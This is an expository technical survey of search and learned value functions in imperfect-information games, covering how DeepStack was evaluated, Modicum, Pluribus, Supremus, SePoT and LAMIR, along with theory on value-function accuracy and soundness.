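The International Federation of Poker recruited 33 players from 17 countries, all of whom described themselves as professionals when they registered. Each had four weeks between 7 November and 12 December 2016 to play 3,000 hands online. The top three would receive 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars. Eleven players completed their matches, one of them after the deadline. In all, the players played 44,852 hands.

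DeepStack won 492 ± 220 mbb/g (95% confidence interval), almost ten times what professionals consider a sizable margin. But the interval is wide, and the results of individual 3,000-hand matches are mostly luck. Martin Sturc, who finished first among the humans, beat DeepStack by 515 ± 575 mbb/g in actual chips.

The researchers therefore adjusted the results for luck with a method that Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *AIVAT*, had developed. It starts from the chips won and adds a correction for each random event whose probabilities are known. If $u(a)$ is an estimate of DeepStack's expected winnings after outcome $a$, and the actual outcome was $o$, the correction is

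$$\mathbb{E}_a[u(a)]-u(o)$$

Suppose a heart on the turn would raise DeepStack's expected winnings to 400 chips, any other card would reduce them to 0, and a heart comes a quarter of the time. The average is 100. If a heart comes, the method subtracts 300 chips from the result to correct for good luck. Otherwise, it adds 100. Over many hands, these corrections average zero ($0.25\times(-300)+0.75\times100=0$).

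The method applies the same correction to DeepStack's own random choices, such as whether to bluff, because the researchers know their probabilities. It also replaces the result of the one hand DeepStack held with an average over all the hands it could have held and played in the same way. It doesn't correct for the opponents' choices, because nobody knows their probabilities.

The corrections average to zero even if the estimates $u$ are bad, so they favour neither player, but better estimates remove more of the luck. DeepStack's own value estimates reduced the standard deviation by 85%, which makes 3,000 adjusted hands about as informative as 130,000 ordinary ones.

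The estimates have to be fixed before anyone sees the results. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, took hands from matches between professionals and Pluribus, a six-player poker program, and chose the estimates afterwards to produce the results they wanted. They could make every player appear to win by more than 2,000 mbb/g, or make the same player appear to be either a winner or a loser with high statistical significance. DeepStack's networks were finished before its matches began, which prevents this kind of tuning.

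After the adjustment, DeepStack's margin was 486 ± 40 mbb/g. Against the 11 players who completed their matches it averaged 394, and it beat 10 of them by a statistically significant margin. These four show how much the adjustment could change an individual result:

| Player | DeepStack's actual winnings (mbb/g) | After luck adjustment (mbb/g) |
|---|---|---|
| Martin Sturc | −515 ± 575 | 70 ± 119 |
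| Phil Laak | 774 ± 677 | 212 ± 143 |
| Dmitry Lesnoy | −87 ± 753 | 411 ± 138 |
| Muskan Sethi | 2,144 ± 1,019 | 1,009 ± 184 |

The adjustment removes the luck of the cards but doesn't correct for weak opponents. Two of the players who finished, Sethi and one other, each lost about 1,000 mbb/g, more than the 750 they would have lost by folding every hand. The 22 players who stopped early lost an average of about 740. These losses suggest that many of the players were unfamiliar with the heads-up game, careless, or experimenting. Only three people could win prizes, so a player who fell behind had little reason to play carefully. Zarick, Pellegrino and colleagues later went through the published hands and judged, in *Unlocking the Potential of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks* (2020), that many of the human opponents had played far from sound strategy.

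The best estimate of DeepStack's strength against good players comes from its results against the six strongest finishers, whom it beat by between 70 and 212 mbb/g after adjustment. Libratus beat its four specialists by 147 mbb/g. Murray Campbell, an IBM computer scientist who had worked on Deep Blue, told Scientific American in *Time to Fold, Humans* that it was unclear which program was better, since Libratus had faced more elite players and DeepStack had won by larger margins. The two programs have not played each other in any published match.

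### The local best-response test

A match against people may not reveal weaknesses that a better-informed opponent could exploit. To look for them, Moravčík and colleagues used local best response, a test Lisý and Bowling had used to expose weaknesses in older programs. In this test, the opponent knows the program's exact range and acts as if nobody will bet again.

For example, suppose the pot is 100 chips and the tester has a 45% chance of winning. Checking is worth 45. A bet of 100 would make the program fold half the time, and against the hands that remained the tester would win 35%. The bet is worth

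$$0.5\times100+0.5\times(0.35\times200-0.65\times100)=52.5$$

so the tester bets. The researchers ran the test in four versions, which differed in the actions the tester could use on each round. The table gives the tester's winnings in mbb/g, so a negative number means that it lost to the program.

| Program | Fold and call only | Pot-sized and all-in bets, turn and river | 56 bet sizes, turn and river | 56 bet sizes, flop only |
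|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean (2014) | 721 | 3,852 | 4,675 | 983 |
| Slumbot (2016) | 522 | 4,020 | 3,763 | 1,227 |
| Act1 (2016) | 407 | 2,597 | 3,302 | 847 |
| Full Cards | −424 | −536 | 2,403 | 1,008 |
| DeepStack | −428 | −383 | −775 | −602 |

The tester lost to DeepStack in every version. The last column matters most for the learned evaluation because the tester concentrated its bets on the flop, where DeepStack relies on its networks more than on the turn or river. The third column supports the claim that DeepStack can handle bets of any size. Changing the actions in DeepStack's own search made no clear difference, since the tester lost between 383 and 479 with each of the three sets the researchers tried.

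The test can prove that a program is weak but not that it is strong, because the tester is greedy and often bets too early. Against a program that calls every bet, the best reply is to wait until all the cards are dealt and then go all-in with the better half of hands, which wins about 50 big blinds a hand. Lisý and Bowling found that the tester won only 34 when it could bet on every round, because it went all-in as soon as it was a slight favourite.

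The results for Full Cards show more directly that a program can beat the tester and still be exploitable. Full Cards treated every hand separately but was built with only one bet size besides all-in. When the tester had to use the same bets, it lost 536 mbb/g to Full Cards, more than it lost to DeepStack in the same version of the test. A perfect reply restricted to those bets would have won 90 mbb/g. When the tester could use other bet sizes, it won 2,403 mbb/g.

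The tester's loss of 383 mbb/g or more to DeepStack therefore leaves DeepStack's true exploitability unknown, but it does rule out flaws as easy to find as those of the older programs. Avoiding those flaws does not guarantee beating the programs that have them. A later reconstruction of DeepStack also beat the tester, but Zarick and colleagues report that it lost to Slumbot by 63 ± 40 mbb/g over 150,000 hands.

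## Letting the opponent choose the continuation, 2018–2026

DeepStack made each leaf's value depend on both players' ranges, so its developers had to solve millions of poker situations to train its networks, and the program had to rerun the networks on every CFR iteration. In the 2018 paper that introduced the Rock-Paper-Scissors variant, Brown and colleagues proposed a method that needed less computation. At each leaf, the opponent chooses one of several fixed strategies for the rest of the game. Each strategy gives the leaf a different value, and these values do not change when the ranges do.

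### Repairing the Rock-Paper-Scissors search

The one-ply search failed because it assumed that player 2 would always reply with the 40/40/20 equilibrium mix. Suppose player 2 can instead pick any row of the table below. The last three rows take the equilibrium mix, multiply the probability of one reply by 10, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1. The entries are player 1's average winnings.

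| Player 2's continuation | After Rock | After Paper | After Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium mix | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| More Rock (87/9/4) | 0 | +0.78 | −1.57 |
| More Paper (9/87/4) | −0.78 | 0 | +1.57 |
| More Scissors (14/14/71) | +1.29 | −1.29 | 0 |

Player 2 cannot tell the three leaves apart, so the same row has to apply to all of them. If player 1 always plays Rock, player 2 picks the row with more Paper and wins 0.78 a game. Player 1 avoids a loss only if the average of every row is at least 0. With probabilities $r$, $p$ and $s$ for Rock, Paper and Scissors, this means

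$$p-2s\ge0,\qquad 2s-r\ge0,\qquad r-p\ge0$$

Together these give $p\ge2s\ge r\ge p$, so $r=p=2s$ and the search returns exactly 40/40/20.

The result depends on which continuations are in the table. Without the last row, always playing Paper would look as good as the equilibrium, since its remaining entries are 0, +0.78 and 0. But an opponent who always played Scissors would win 2 points every game.

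### What the method guarantees

Brown and colleagues prove that a search of this kind can find an equilibrium if the opponent has enough strategies to choose from. Suppose player 1 can play anything before the leaves but must follow an equilibrium strategy $\sigma_1^*$ after them, while player 2 can play anything throughout. Player 1 then has no better strategy before the leaves than $\sigma_1^*$, because player 2 has every option available in the full game.

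A pure strategy is one that never randomizes, and every strategy of player 2 is a mixture of pure ones. If player 2 chooses pure strategy $\sigma_2^n$ with probability $q_n$, the leaf $h$ is worth

$$v(h)=\sum_n q_n\,v_1(h\mid\sigma_1^*,\sigma_2^n)$$

to player 1. The search therefore needs only the values $v_1(h\mid\sigma_1^*,\sigma_2^n)$, one for each pure strategy at each leaf, and does not need $\sigma_1^*$ itself. A search that starts in the middle of a game also needs the most the opponent could expect with each holding at the starting point, as in re-solving.

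No program can meet these conditions in a large game, because nobody knows $\sigma_1^*$ and there are too many pure strategies to consider. Ten decisions with two options each already allow 1,024. In practice, the program replaces $\sigma_1^*$ with a blueprint like the one Libratus used and offers the opponent fewer than a dozen continuations. The opponent chooses separately at each information set, so even ten continuations allow $10^{100}$ combinations across 100 information sets.

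### Making the strategies

The simpler way to make continuations is to bias the blueprint, as in the table above. In poker, the program can make one biased version by multiplying the blueprint's probability of folding by 10 at every decision and rescaling, and two more by doing the same for calling and for raising. If the blueprint were an exact equilibrium, each biased version would still be a best reply to it, because an equilibrium strategy randomizes only between equally good actions.

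The other way builds the set through repeated searches:

1. Start with the opponent's blueprint as the only continuation, and solve the depth-limited game.
2. Compute the opponent's best reply to a player who follows this solution and then the blueprint.
3. Add this reply to the set, solve again, and repeat.

In the Rock-Paper-Scissors variant, the first search might return a strategy of always playing Rock, which adds Paper, the best reply, to the set. The next search might return always Paper, which adds Scissors, and the one after that always Scissors, which adds Rock. With all three replies in the set, only the 40/40/20 mix avoids a loss. According to Brown and colleagues, computing a best reply to a fixed strategy in a large game takes about one-thousandth of the computation needed to find an equilibrium.

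Because the blueprint only approximates an equilibrium, a new reply may beat it by more than any strategy could beat an exact one. The search would then overrate the opponent and play too cautiously. Brown and colleagues suggest lowering the values of such replies or giving the searching player a choice of continuations as well.

### Modicum

Brown and colleagues used the method in Modicum, a program for heads-up no-limit hold'em. They computed its blueprint in 700 core-hours with 16 GB of memory. During play, Modicum ran on a 4-core processor and took about 20 seconds per hand. Two earlier champions had needed far more computation and memory in advance. Baby Tartanian8 used about 2 million core-hours and 18 TB, and Slumbot, which won the 2018 computer competition, used 250,000 core-hours and 2 TB.

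In the first two betting rounds, Modicum searched to the end of the current round, and after that it searched to the end of the game. At the end of the first round, the opponent could choose among ten continuations, built by repeated search, whose values fit in a 240 MB table. At the end of the second round, the opponent could choose among four: the blueprint and three versions of it, biased toward folding, calling and raising respectively. Modicum estimated the values of these four with rollouts.

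The match results, in mbb/g with 95% confidence intervals, separate the effect of searching from the effect of multiple leaf values.

| Version of Modicum | Against Baby Tartanian8 | Against Slumbot |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint without search | −57 ± 13 | −11 ± 8 |
| Search with one value per leaf | −10 ± 8 | −1 ± 15 |
| Search with several values per leaf | 6 ± 5 | 11 ± 9 |

Against Baby Tartanian8, searching with a single value per leaf improved Modicum's result by 47 mbb/g. Using multiple values added another 16 mbb/g, which turned a narrow loss into a narrow win. Libratus had beaten Baby Tartanian8 by 63 mbb/g, and Brown and colleagues thought Modicum was probably weaker than Libratus.

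Another version of Modicum used a trained neural network instead of rollouts at the end of the second round. The network took 34 numbers describing the situation and returned four values, one for each continuation. It ran only once per leaf, before solving began. This version won 2 ± 9 mbb/g against Baby Tartanian8, which is consistent with no advantage, and took 31 seconds per hand.

To measure exploitability exactly, the researchers used flop hold'em, a version of the game that ends after the second betting round. The opponent bet three-quarters of the pot, but the prepared strategy covered only bets of half the pot and the full pot. With one value per leaf, searching for a reply left the program more exploitable than rounding the bet to one of those sizes. Adding values reduced exploitability, and with 16 it was close to that of a strategy that had included the bet from the start. Solving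 this case to the end of the game would have required a search about 10,000 times larger.

The theoretical guarantee did not fully apply to Modicum's play in the larger game because the program used unsafe solving on the first two rounds and at the start of the third, as Brown and colleagues explain in an appendix. Two versions of local best response, the greedy test used on DeepStack, found no weakness and lost to Modicum by 570 and 1,377 mbb/g.

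### Pluribus and six-player poker

Both earlier approaches need much more computation when there are more players. Libratus had to solve the rest of the game, which grows exponentially with the number of players, and DeepStack needed solved training situations for every player's range. Brown and Sandholm (2019) instead used several continuations per leaf in Pluribus, a program for six-player no-limit hold'em.

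At a leaf, every player still in the hand chooses one of four continuations: the blueprint, or the blueprint with the probability of folding, calling or raising multiplied by 5. With three players left, there are $4^3=64$ combinations. The searching player also chooses, unlike in Modicum. *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) explains that letting only the opponent choose gives the opponent too much power and makes the program defensive.

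Pluribus computed its blueprint by self-play in eight days on one 64-core server, for an estimated $144 at cloud prices. It played mostly from the blueprint in the first betting round and searched on every later round, using two processors and no graphics cards. If more than two players remained at the start of the second round, the search in that round stopped at the start of the third or after the second raise, whichever came first. Pluribus used a form of unsafe search that always restarted from the beginning of the current betting round, so the opponents modeled in the search could change their strategy for actions they had already taken in that round.

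Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus against poker professionals who had each won more than a million dollars. In one experiment, five people from a pool of 13 played with one copy of Pluribus for 10,000 hands over 12 days. The professionals divided $50,000 according to their results and played under fixed aliases, so they could study each opponent's habits. In the other experiment, Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, which could not collude.

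| Experiment | Pluribus's margin (mbb/g) | Standard error | One-tailed p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five humans, one Pluribus | 48 | 25 | 0.028 |
| One human, five copies of Pluribus | 32 | 15 | 0.014 |

The margins include an adjustment for luck. Brown and Sandholm call 48 mbb/g a very high win rate in the six-player game, but the estimate is imprecise, and a two-tailed test would give a p-value of about 0.056 for the first experiment. Elias lost 40 mbb/g and Ferguson lost 25, though Ferguson's loss was not statistically significant by itself.

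These matches are the main evidence for Pluribus because the theory covers only two-player zero-sum games. With more players, CFR may not reach an equilibrium, and an equilibrium may not protect a player who uses it. In Brown and Sandholm's example, each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, but players who each compute a different one may end up close together.

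### The dispute over DeepStack

When Brown and colleagues introduced Modicum, they argued that DeepStack's approach might be too inefficient for poker. Training DeepStack took more than a million core-hours, but its developers had not shown that it could beat earlier top programs. Modicum beat two of those programs with less than a thousandth of that computation. Brown and colleagues also objected that a range-based network has large inputs and outputs and must be rerun throughout the search.

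They also described advantages of DeepStack's method. It does not need a blueprint already close to equilibrium, so it is better suited to learning from self-play. Its search does not get slower as the evaluation gets more precise, whereas solving with multiple continuations takes more computation as their number grows. Kovařík and colleagues later treated both methods as value functions within one theory.

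Zarick and colleagues, including Noam Brown, first author on the 2018 paper, tested the criticism directly in 2020. They rebuilt DeepStack from its published description, except that their version stopped its turn search at the river and used a network there, because DeepStack's developers had never described how it grouped river hands. The rebuilt version's network errors were mostly lower than DeepStack's, and it folded similar hands when it acted first.

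They then built an improved program, Supremus, which kept the design of DeepStack's networks but changed much of what surrounded them:

- **Solver:** a new variant of CFR ignored the first 100 iterations when averaging strategies and gave later iterations more weight.
- **Speed:** the whole solver ran on a graphics card and completed 1,000 iterations on the flop in 0.8 seconds, more than six times faster than DeepStack.
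- **Training data:** Supremus learned from 50 million river, 20 million turn and 5 million flop situations, each solved with 4,000 iterations per player. This was twice as many turn situations and five times as many flop situations as DeepStack had used.
- **Bets:** Supremus considered six bet sizes besides all-in for the first action in a search, while DeepStack considered three.

| Measure | DeepStack | Rebuilt DeepStack | Supremus |
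|---|---|---|---|
| Turn network, loss on new situations | 0.026 | 0.016 | 0.010 |
| Flop network, loss on new situations | 0.034 | 0.028 | 0.011 |
| Winnings against local best response (mbb/g) | 428 | 536 | 951 |
| Winnings against Slumbot (mbb/g) | not tested | −63 ± 40 | 176 ± 44 |

The ranges in the last row are one standard error, and each match lasted 150,000 hands. The rebuilt program's loss is 1.6 standard errors from zero, which is weak evidence that DeepStack was worse than Slumbot. Supremus's win and its 239 mbb/g improvement over the rebuilt program are each four standard errors from zero.

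Supremus showed that range-based networks can beat a top program, and its margin over Slumbot was much larger than Modicum's 11 mbb/g. But its networks needed several times more solved situations than DeepStack's, so the objection about computation remains.

It is also unclear which change mattered most, because Zarick and colleagues played Slumbot only with all the changes combined. They did measure the solver's convergence and the networks' errors separately. The new solver and the faster code together reached an exploitability of 3 mbb/g more than 5,000 times faster on the same hardware.

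### Adding search to a trained policy

Modicum and Pluribus needed a blueprint computed for a simplified version of the game. In larger games, researchers often train a policy network directly by self-play instead. One such method, Regularized Nash Dynamics (RNaD), adjusts the rewards during training so that the policy moves toward an equilibrium. The trained network plays without looking ahead and can make obvious mistakes.

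*Look-ahead Search on Top of Policy Networks in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubíček, Burch and Lisý, 2023) gives an example from a small version of Battleships, in which players shoot at ships hidden on each other's boards. In one late position, only five squares could contain the remaining ship, but after three days of training, the RNaD network aimed at those squares less than 45% of the time.

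The program SePoT trains without search. From the same self-play games that train its policy, it also learns ten variations on that policy and a critic network. Each training step shifts the policy slightly, and SePoT learns the typical directions of these shifts to produce the variations, which serve as continuations for the opponent. The critic takes a fully specified situation, including both players' hidden information, and estimates its value if the opponent follows each variation while the player follows the original policy.

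During play, the critic supplies the leaf values for a CFR search and the opponent's values needed for safe re-solving, while the policy network supplies the program's own range. SePoT can therefore start searching at any point, whereas DeepStack had to carry these quantities forward from earlier searches. This helps in Battleships, where early positions have far too many possible ship arrangements to search but later ones have few.

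The critic can also produce a value vector. Given the players' ranges, the program assumes the opponent chooses the variation that is worst for the searching player, then averages the critic's values over the opponent's possible holdings. Kubíček and colleagues suggest using these values to train a range-based network like DeepStack's without solving any subgames. The network's accuracy would depend on how well the ten variations covered the opponent's real options.

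SePoT played more than 100,000 games against RNaD's policy network on its own in each version of Battleships and Goofspiel. In Goofspiel, players secretly bid cards from their hands to win point cards. SePoT searched only when the remaining subgame had fewer than a set number of possible histories. The table shows its average reward per game when that limit was 100,000.

| Game | SePoT's average reward |
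|---|---|
| Goofspiel, 8 cards, random order | 0.031 |
| Goofspiel, 13 cards, descending order | 0.035 |
| Goofspiel, 13 cards, random order | 0.014 |
| Battleships, 3-by-3 board | 0.065 |
| Battleships, 5-by-5 board | 0.835 |
| Battleships, 7-by-7 board | 0.421 |

If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, 0.835 means winning about 92% of games and 0.035 means about 52%. The gains in Goofspiel were small because most subgames were too large to search. In games small enough to measure exploitability, SePoT's search was no more exploitable than the policy network, and the search improved when it looked two or three moves ahead instead of one. In five-card Goofspiel, 22 hand-written variations worked better than the learned ones, so the choice of continuations still limited the method.

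### Putting a known opponent at the leaves

A list of continuations can also represent an opponent who plays badly. Equilibrium values reflect good play beyond the depth limit, so a search that uses a network trained on them cannot exploit mistakes the opponent would make there. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (Milec, Kovařík and Lisý, 2025) replaces the opponent's list of continuations with a model of how that particular opponent plays.

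Relying entirely on a model of the opponent would be risky if the model were wrong, so the program assumes that the opponent follows the model with probability $p$ and otherwise plays as well as possible against the program. In poker and Battleships, the program won more than twice as much as earlier methods against opponents who made mistakes beyond the depth limit. The method needs the model in advance and does not learn how an opponent plays.

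### Learning a smaller game to search

SePoT needs the rules of the game and a way to list every situation consistent with the public state. LAMIR, the program Kubíček and Lisý (2025) present in *Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games*, needs neither. Like MuZero, it learns a substitute for the rules from recorded games. It also learns to sort each player's information sets at a public state into at most $L$ groups, and its search treats all members of a group alike.

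LAMIR trains an RNaD policy, its variations and the leaf values at the same time. Both players choose a variation at the leaves, so with $T$ variations each leaf has $T^2$ values. With $L$ groups and $A$ actions per player, a search $D$ moves deep has at most $L^2A^{2D}T^2$ end points. For example, 10 groups, 13 actions, a depth of one move and four variations give at most $10^2\times13^2\times4^2=270{,}400$, however many situations the real public state contains.

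Kubíček and Lisý tested two ways of grouping information sets in Goofspiel with 10, 13 and 15 cards, where some public states contain more than $10^{18}$ situations. The table shows LAMIR's win rate against separately trained RNaD networks.

| Information sets grouped by | 10 cards | 13 cards | 15 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal actions | 54.5% | 60.7% | 80.5% |
| RNaD's strategy | 61.6% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

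LAMIR won more than half its games in every test, including 13-card Goofspiel, where SePoT had won only about 52%. Neither grouping was consistently better than the other. In games small enough to measure exploitability, LAMIR was less exploitable than RNaD when $L$ was large enough. Its exploitability did not reach zero even when every information set had its own group, mainly because the learned rules predicted some rewards inaccurately.

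The learned model does not represent chance events such as dealing cards, so LAMIR is not designed for poker. Grouping can also make a player in the simplified game forget something they knew, and CFR's convergence guarantee generally requires players to remember everything. Kubíček and Lisý note that CFR can still converge if new public information depends only on earlier public information and the current actions. Goofspiel meets this condition, but Battleships and Stratego do not.

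## How accurate the value vector must be

Errors in a learned evaluator carry over to the search that uses it, and more CFR iterations do not remove them. Suppose that folding a hand is worth 0 and calling is worth −0.05 of the pot, but the network returns +0.05 for the position after a call. On every iteration, CFR credits calling with a gain that does not exist, so the solver calls and loses 5% of the pot on average each time. If the network returned −0.15, its error would be the same size, but the solver would lose nothing because it would still fold.

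### DeepStack's error bound

Moravčík and colleagues prove a limit on how much such errors can cost DeepStack's method in total:

$$\text{exploitability}<k_1\,\epsilon+\frac{k_2}{\sqrt{T}}$$

$T$ is the number of CFR iterations in each search. The first term comes from the network's errors and stays the same however long the solver runs. The second comes from stopping the solver early. $\epsilon$ is the sum of the absolute errors over all of a player's hands at a leaf, so an error of 0.01 on each of 100 hands counts as much as an error of 1 on a single hand. A leaf can have several correct value vectors, so the proof measures the error against the one nearest to the network's output.

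The constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ depend on the game and on where the search stops. In the proof for a single search, $k_1$ is the number of subgames below the depth limit, and $k_2$ is $\Delta\,|\mathcal I|\,\sqrt{A}$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the best and worst possible results, $|\mathcal I|$ is the number of information sets above the depth limit, and $A$ is the number of actions.

DeepStack searches again at every decision, so the errors accumulate. After $d$ re-solving steps, the bound is

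$$\frac{(d+1)\,k}{\sqrt{T}}+(2d+1)\,j\,\epsilon$$

where $k$ and $j$ are the largest values of $k_2$ and $k_1$ in any of the searches. Each step adds the network's error twice, because the opponent's stored values already contain it and the new search makes fresh errors at its own leaves. With four re-solving steps, the multiplier on $j\epsilon$ is 9.

Moravčík and colleagues do not calculate the constants for hold'em, but a rough calculation shows how large they are. For a search with only one decision point on the flop, 1,176 possible hands and four actions, $k_2=400\times1{,}176\times2$, or about 940,000 big blinds, where 400 is the difference in big blinds between the best and worst results. After DeepStack's 1,000 iterations, the second term alone is nearly 30,000 big blinds, although a player can lose only 200 in a hand. It would take about 22 million iterations for the term to fall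 below 200. The theorem therefore gives no useful estimate of DeepStack's actual exploitability.

The theorem also doesn't cover DeepStack as built, because of its short list of bets and the other shortcuts described earlier. The network's published losses can't be used as $\epsilon$, because they are averages over random poker situations, while $\epsilon$ has to bound the error at every leaf for every pair of ranges the solver tries.

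### Three kinds of correct value

The bound assumes that the network's target is correct for every hand that matters to the solver. Kovařík and colleagues worked out which hands those are. In their theory, a value function gives each leaf a value that can depend on the strategies that led there. The depth-limited game needs more than the right equilibria. For example, they describe a function that takes a point from any player whose strategy is exploitable when the opponent's is not. The resulting game has exactly the right equilibria, but a program could find one only by chance, because the function doesn't indicate which leaves are good.

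They distinguish three kinds of optimal value function by the holdings for which the values are correct.

| Kind | Correct for holdings that | How to compute it | Algorithms it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachably optimal | the current strategies bring to the leaf | Fix the play above the leaf and solve the rest | Information-set tree search, evolutionary methods |
| Counterfactually optimal | a player could also bring there by changing only their own play | Solve the rest, then find the best play for holdings with probability 0 | CFR, best replies, probably fictitious play |
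| Universally optimal | could get there only if both players changed their play, as well as all the others | Add random moves to the play above the leaf, solve, and shrink the randomness toward zero | Minimax, as well as the algorithms above |

In fictitious play, an older method, each new strategy is a best reply to the average of the earlier ones. Minimax needs the third kind because it evaluates leaves that neither player would choose to reach.

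Reachably optimal values are enough to calculate what a given strategy would earn if both players continued well, because holdings with probability 0 contribute nothing to the average. They therefore suit evolutionary methods, which only compare the total results of whole strategies.

### Why CFR needs the value of a folded hand

Suppose a player in the small blind always folds jack-four before the flop. The hand never reaches the flop, so its value there never affects a result, but the solver still needs that value to work out whether folding was right.

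Folding loses the small blind of 50 chips. Suppose that calling and then playing well would lose 40 on average, 10 less than folding. A counterfactually optimal function gives the hand its correct value on the flop, so the regret for calling grows by 10 on every iteration and the solver starts to call. A reachably optimal function may return any value for a hand with probability 0. If that value makes calling look like a loss of 200 chips, the solver keeps folding, the hand's probability stays at 0, and the function never has to return the correct value.

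An estimate that is too high does less lasting harm. If the function made calling look profitable, the solver would call with the hand, the hand's probability would rise above 0, and the function would then have to value it correctly. The 1,000-point game described earlier, in which the search settled on a very bad strategy, is an extreme case of an estimate that is too low.

CFR does not need the third kind because it multiplies each leaf's value by the probability that the opponent and chance allow the game to reach it. If the opponent never plays to a leaf, that probability is 0 and the leaf's value has no effect. Kovařík and colleagues prove that depth-limited CFR with counterfactually optimal values has the same guarantees as CFR-D, the method that solves every subgame again on each iteration. With these values, the exploitability of depth-limited CFR's average strategy above the leaves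 approaches zero, but with reachably optimal values it may not.

Solving the rest of the game with CFR produces counterfactually optimal values automatically, as long as the solver keeps the two players' probabilities separate. If it merged them into a single random deal, it would never deal the jack and four, and so would not find their values.

Modicum lets the opponent choose among fixed continuations, which in this theory amounts to using a value function that is optimal against a restricted set of strategies. Kovařík and colleagues conjecture that in practice the errors from an inexact blueprint and from a short list of continuations partly cancel each other out.

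### The information the evaluator needs

A public state and both players' ranges there are enough to compute counterfactually optimal values at that state, without any information about other public states or how the players arrived at these ranges. DeepStack's network relies on this by taking the pot, the cards and the ranges as input and leaving out the order of the bets.

Considering less than the whole public state may not be enough, because changing the probability of one situation can change the value of another. Kovařík and colleagues prove this with a chain of situations in which one of the players cannot tell each situation from the next. In every situation but the last, the players play a matching game, which player 1 wins by choosing the same side as player 2. In the last, player 1 has one good choice and one bad one.

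If the last situation has probability 0, everyone randomizes evenly and the first situation is worth half a point. If the last situation has any positive probability, player 1 leans toward the good choice there and must do the same in the situation before it, because the two look identical to player 1. Player 2 responds, which changes play one situation further back, and so on to the start of the chain. The first situation is then no longer worth half a point, although it hasn't changed. Particular games may still allow a shorter input.

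### Experiments in three small games

Kovařík and colleagues tested how prediction error affects exploitability in games small enough to calculate both. They used Leduc hold'em (poker with a six-card deck) and two bidding games. In their five-card Goofspiel, players learn who won each bid but not which cards were bid. In Oshi-zumo, each player has eight coins and secretly bids some of them to push a wrestler toward the opponent's end of a board.

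For training data, they gave both players random strategies above the depth limit, solved the rest of the game with 1,000 iterations of CFR+ (a faster variant of CFR), and recorded the ranges and values at every public state where the search would stop. The networks were plain, with four to six layers of 200 to 500 units, and all three games used the same input format.

| | Goofspiel | Oshi-zumo | Leduc hold'em |
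|---|---|---|---|
| Information sets | 5,000 | 1,600 | 4,000 |
| Public states at the depth limit | 9 | 17 | 87 |
| Random strategy pairs solved | 12,000 | 6,000 | 2,000 |
| Exploitability with a constant evaluator | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Largest error on a public state left out of training | 2.6 | 0.1 | 0.08 |

They saved each network after every pass through the training data, ran 1,000 iterations of depth-limited CFR+ with each copy, and measured the exploitability of the strategy above the depth limit. As a check, they ran the search with an evaluator that always returned the same number, which gave the poor results in the table. With trained networks, exploitability fell as the prediction error fell, and it dropped below 0.01 in all three games, about as low as CFR+ reached when it solved the whole game. Exploitability became low well before the network's error stopped falling.

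The choice of training loss mattered little. The Huber loss, the average absolute error and the largest single error all rose and fell with exploitability, and training on the Huber loss gave the lowest values of all three. The researchers also tried losses designed for CFR. One gave more weight to hands that players were likely to hold. Another penalized values with the wrong sign, because regret matching can mix in a bad action when a value that should be zero or negative is estimated as slightly positive. None of these losses lowered exploitability or predicted it better than the standard ones.

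The networks also handled the ranges that came up during solving, which differed substantially from the random ones in their training data. Their average Huber loss on ranges taken from CFR-D runs was about 0.001, roughly ten times the best loss in the tuning runs but still around the level at which exploitability was below 0.01. The search usually moved toward the same ranges as CFR-D. In one Leduc public state it found a clearly different solution, but both solutions were exploitable for less than 0.001. This fits the researchers' view that having several correct value vectors causes no trouble in practice.

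Results for public states left out of training varied more between games (last row of the table). Leaving out one of Goofspiel's nine public states removes a ninth of the data, and the network's predictions for it were poor. Leaving out one of Leduc's 87 public states made little difference. Kovařík and colleagues infer that networks for large games would not need to train on every public state.

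The small games made it possible to calculate exploitability exactly, run CFR-D for comparison, and repeat the tests for many networks, but they provide much weaker evidence of how accurate a network has to be in full-size poker. In Leduc, each player has three possible holdings at a public state, compared with over a thousand in hold'em. Between 50,000 and 100,000 training situations were enough for the small games, while DeepStack's turn network used 10 million and still had a much higher loss. Random ranges may also give much poorer coverage with a thousand holdings than with three, which the ReBeL researchers later tested. The best evidence from hold'em is Supremus, which had more accurate networks than the rebuilt DeepStack and played much better, but its developers had also changed the solver.

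The experiments also tested only one search from the start of the game, and the exploitability figure assumes the best possible play after the depth limit. The results therefore could not show how errors build up when a program searches again at every decision.

### Soundness when the strategy is computed during play

Exploitability is defined for a fixed strategy, but a program that searches during play may never produce a complete one. Researchers used to query such a program at every information set, collect its outputs into a table, and measure the table's exploitability. *Sound Algorithms in Imperfect Information Games* (Šustr, Schmid and colleagues, 2020) shows that this can be misleading.

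In one example, player 1 secretly chooses heads or tails. A public coin toss then sends the game to room A or room B, where player 2 chooses heads or tails. Player 1 wins a point if the choices match and loses one if they do not. Player 2 breaks even in expectation, whatever player 1 chooses, if player 2's chances of choosing heads in the two rooms average one half. Always choosing heads in A and tails in B is therefore an equilibrium strategy, and so is the reverse.

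Suppose a program chooses heads in the first room it sees and tails in the other, and remembers both choices. No fixed strategy describes how it plays, because its choice in each room depends on which room it sees first. Querying rooms A and B in either order gives a table with zero exploitability. But the program always chooses heads in its first match, so an opponent who knows this is certain to win that match.

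Šustr and colleagues therefore define soundness over repeated matches. A program is $(k,\epsilon)$-sound if, over any $k$ or more matches and against any opponent, its expected average result is at least as good as that of some fixed strategy within $\epsilon$ of an equilibrium. The program in the example does badly in the first match, but its average result approaches the value of the game as it plays more matches. Checking soundness directly is usually infeasible because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of matches.

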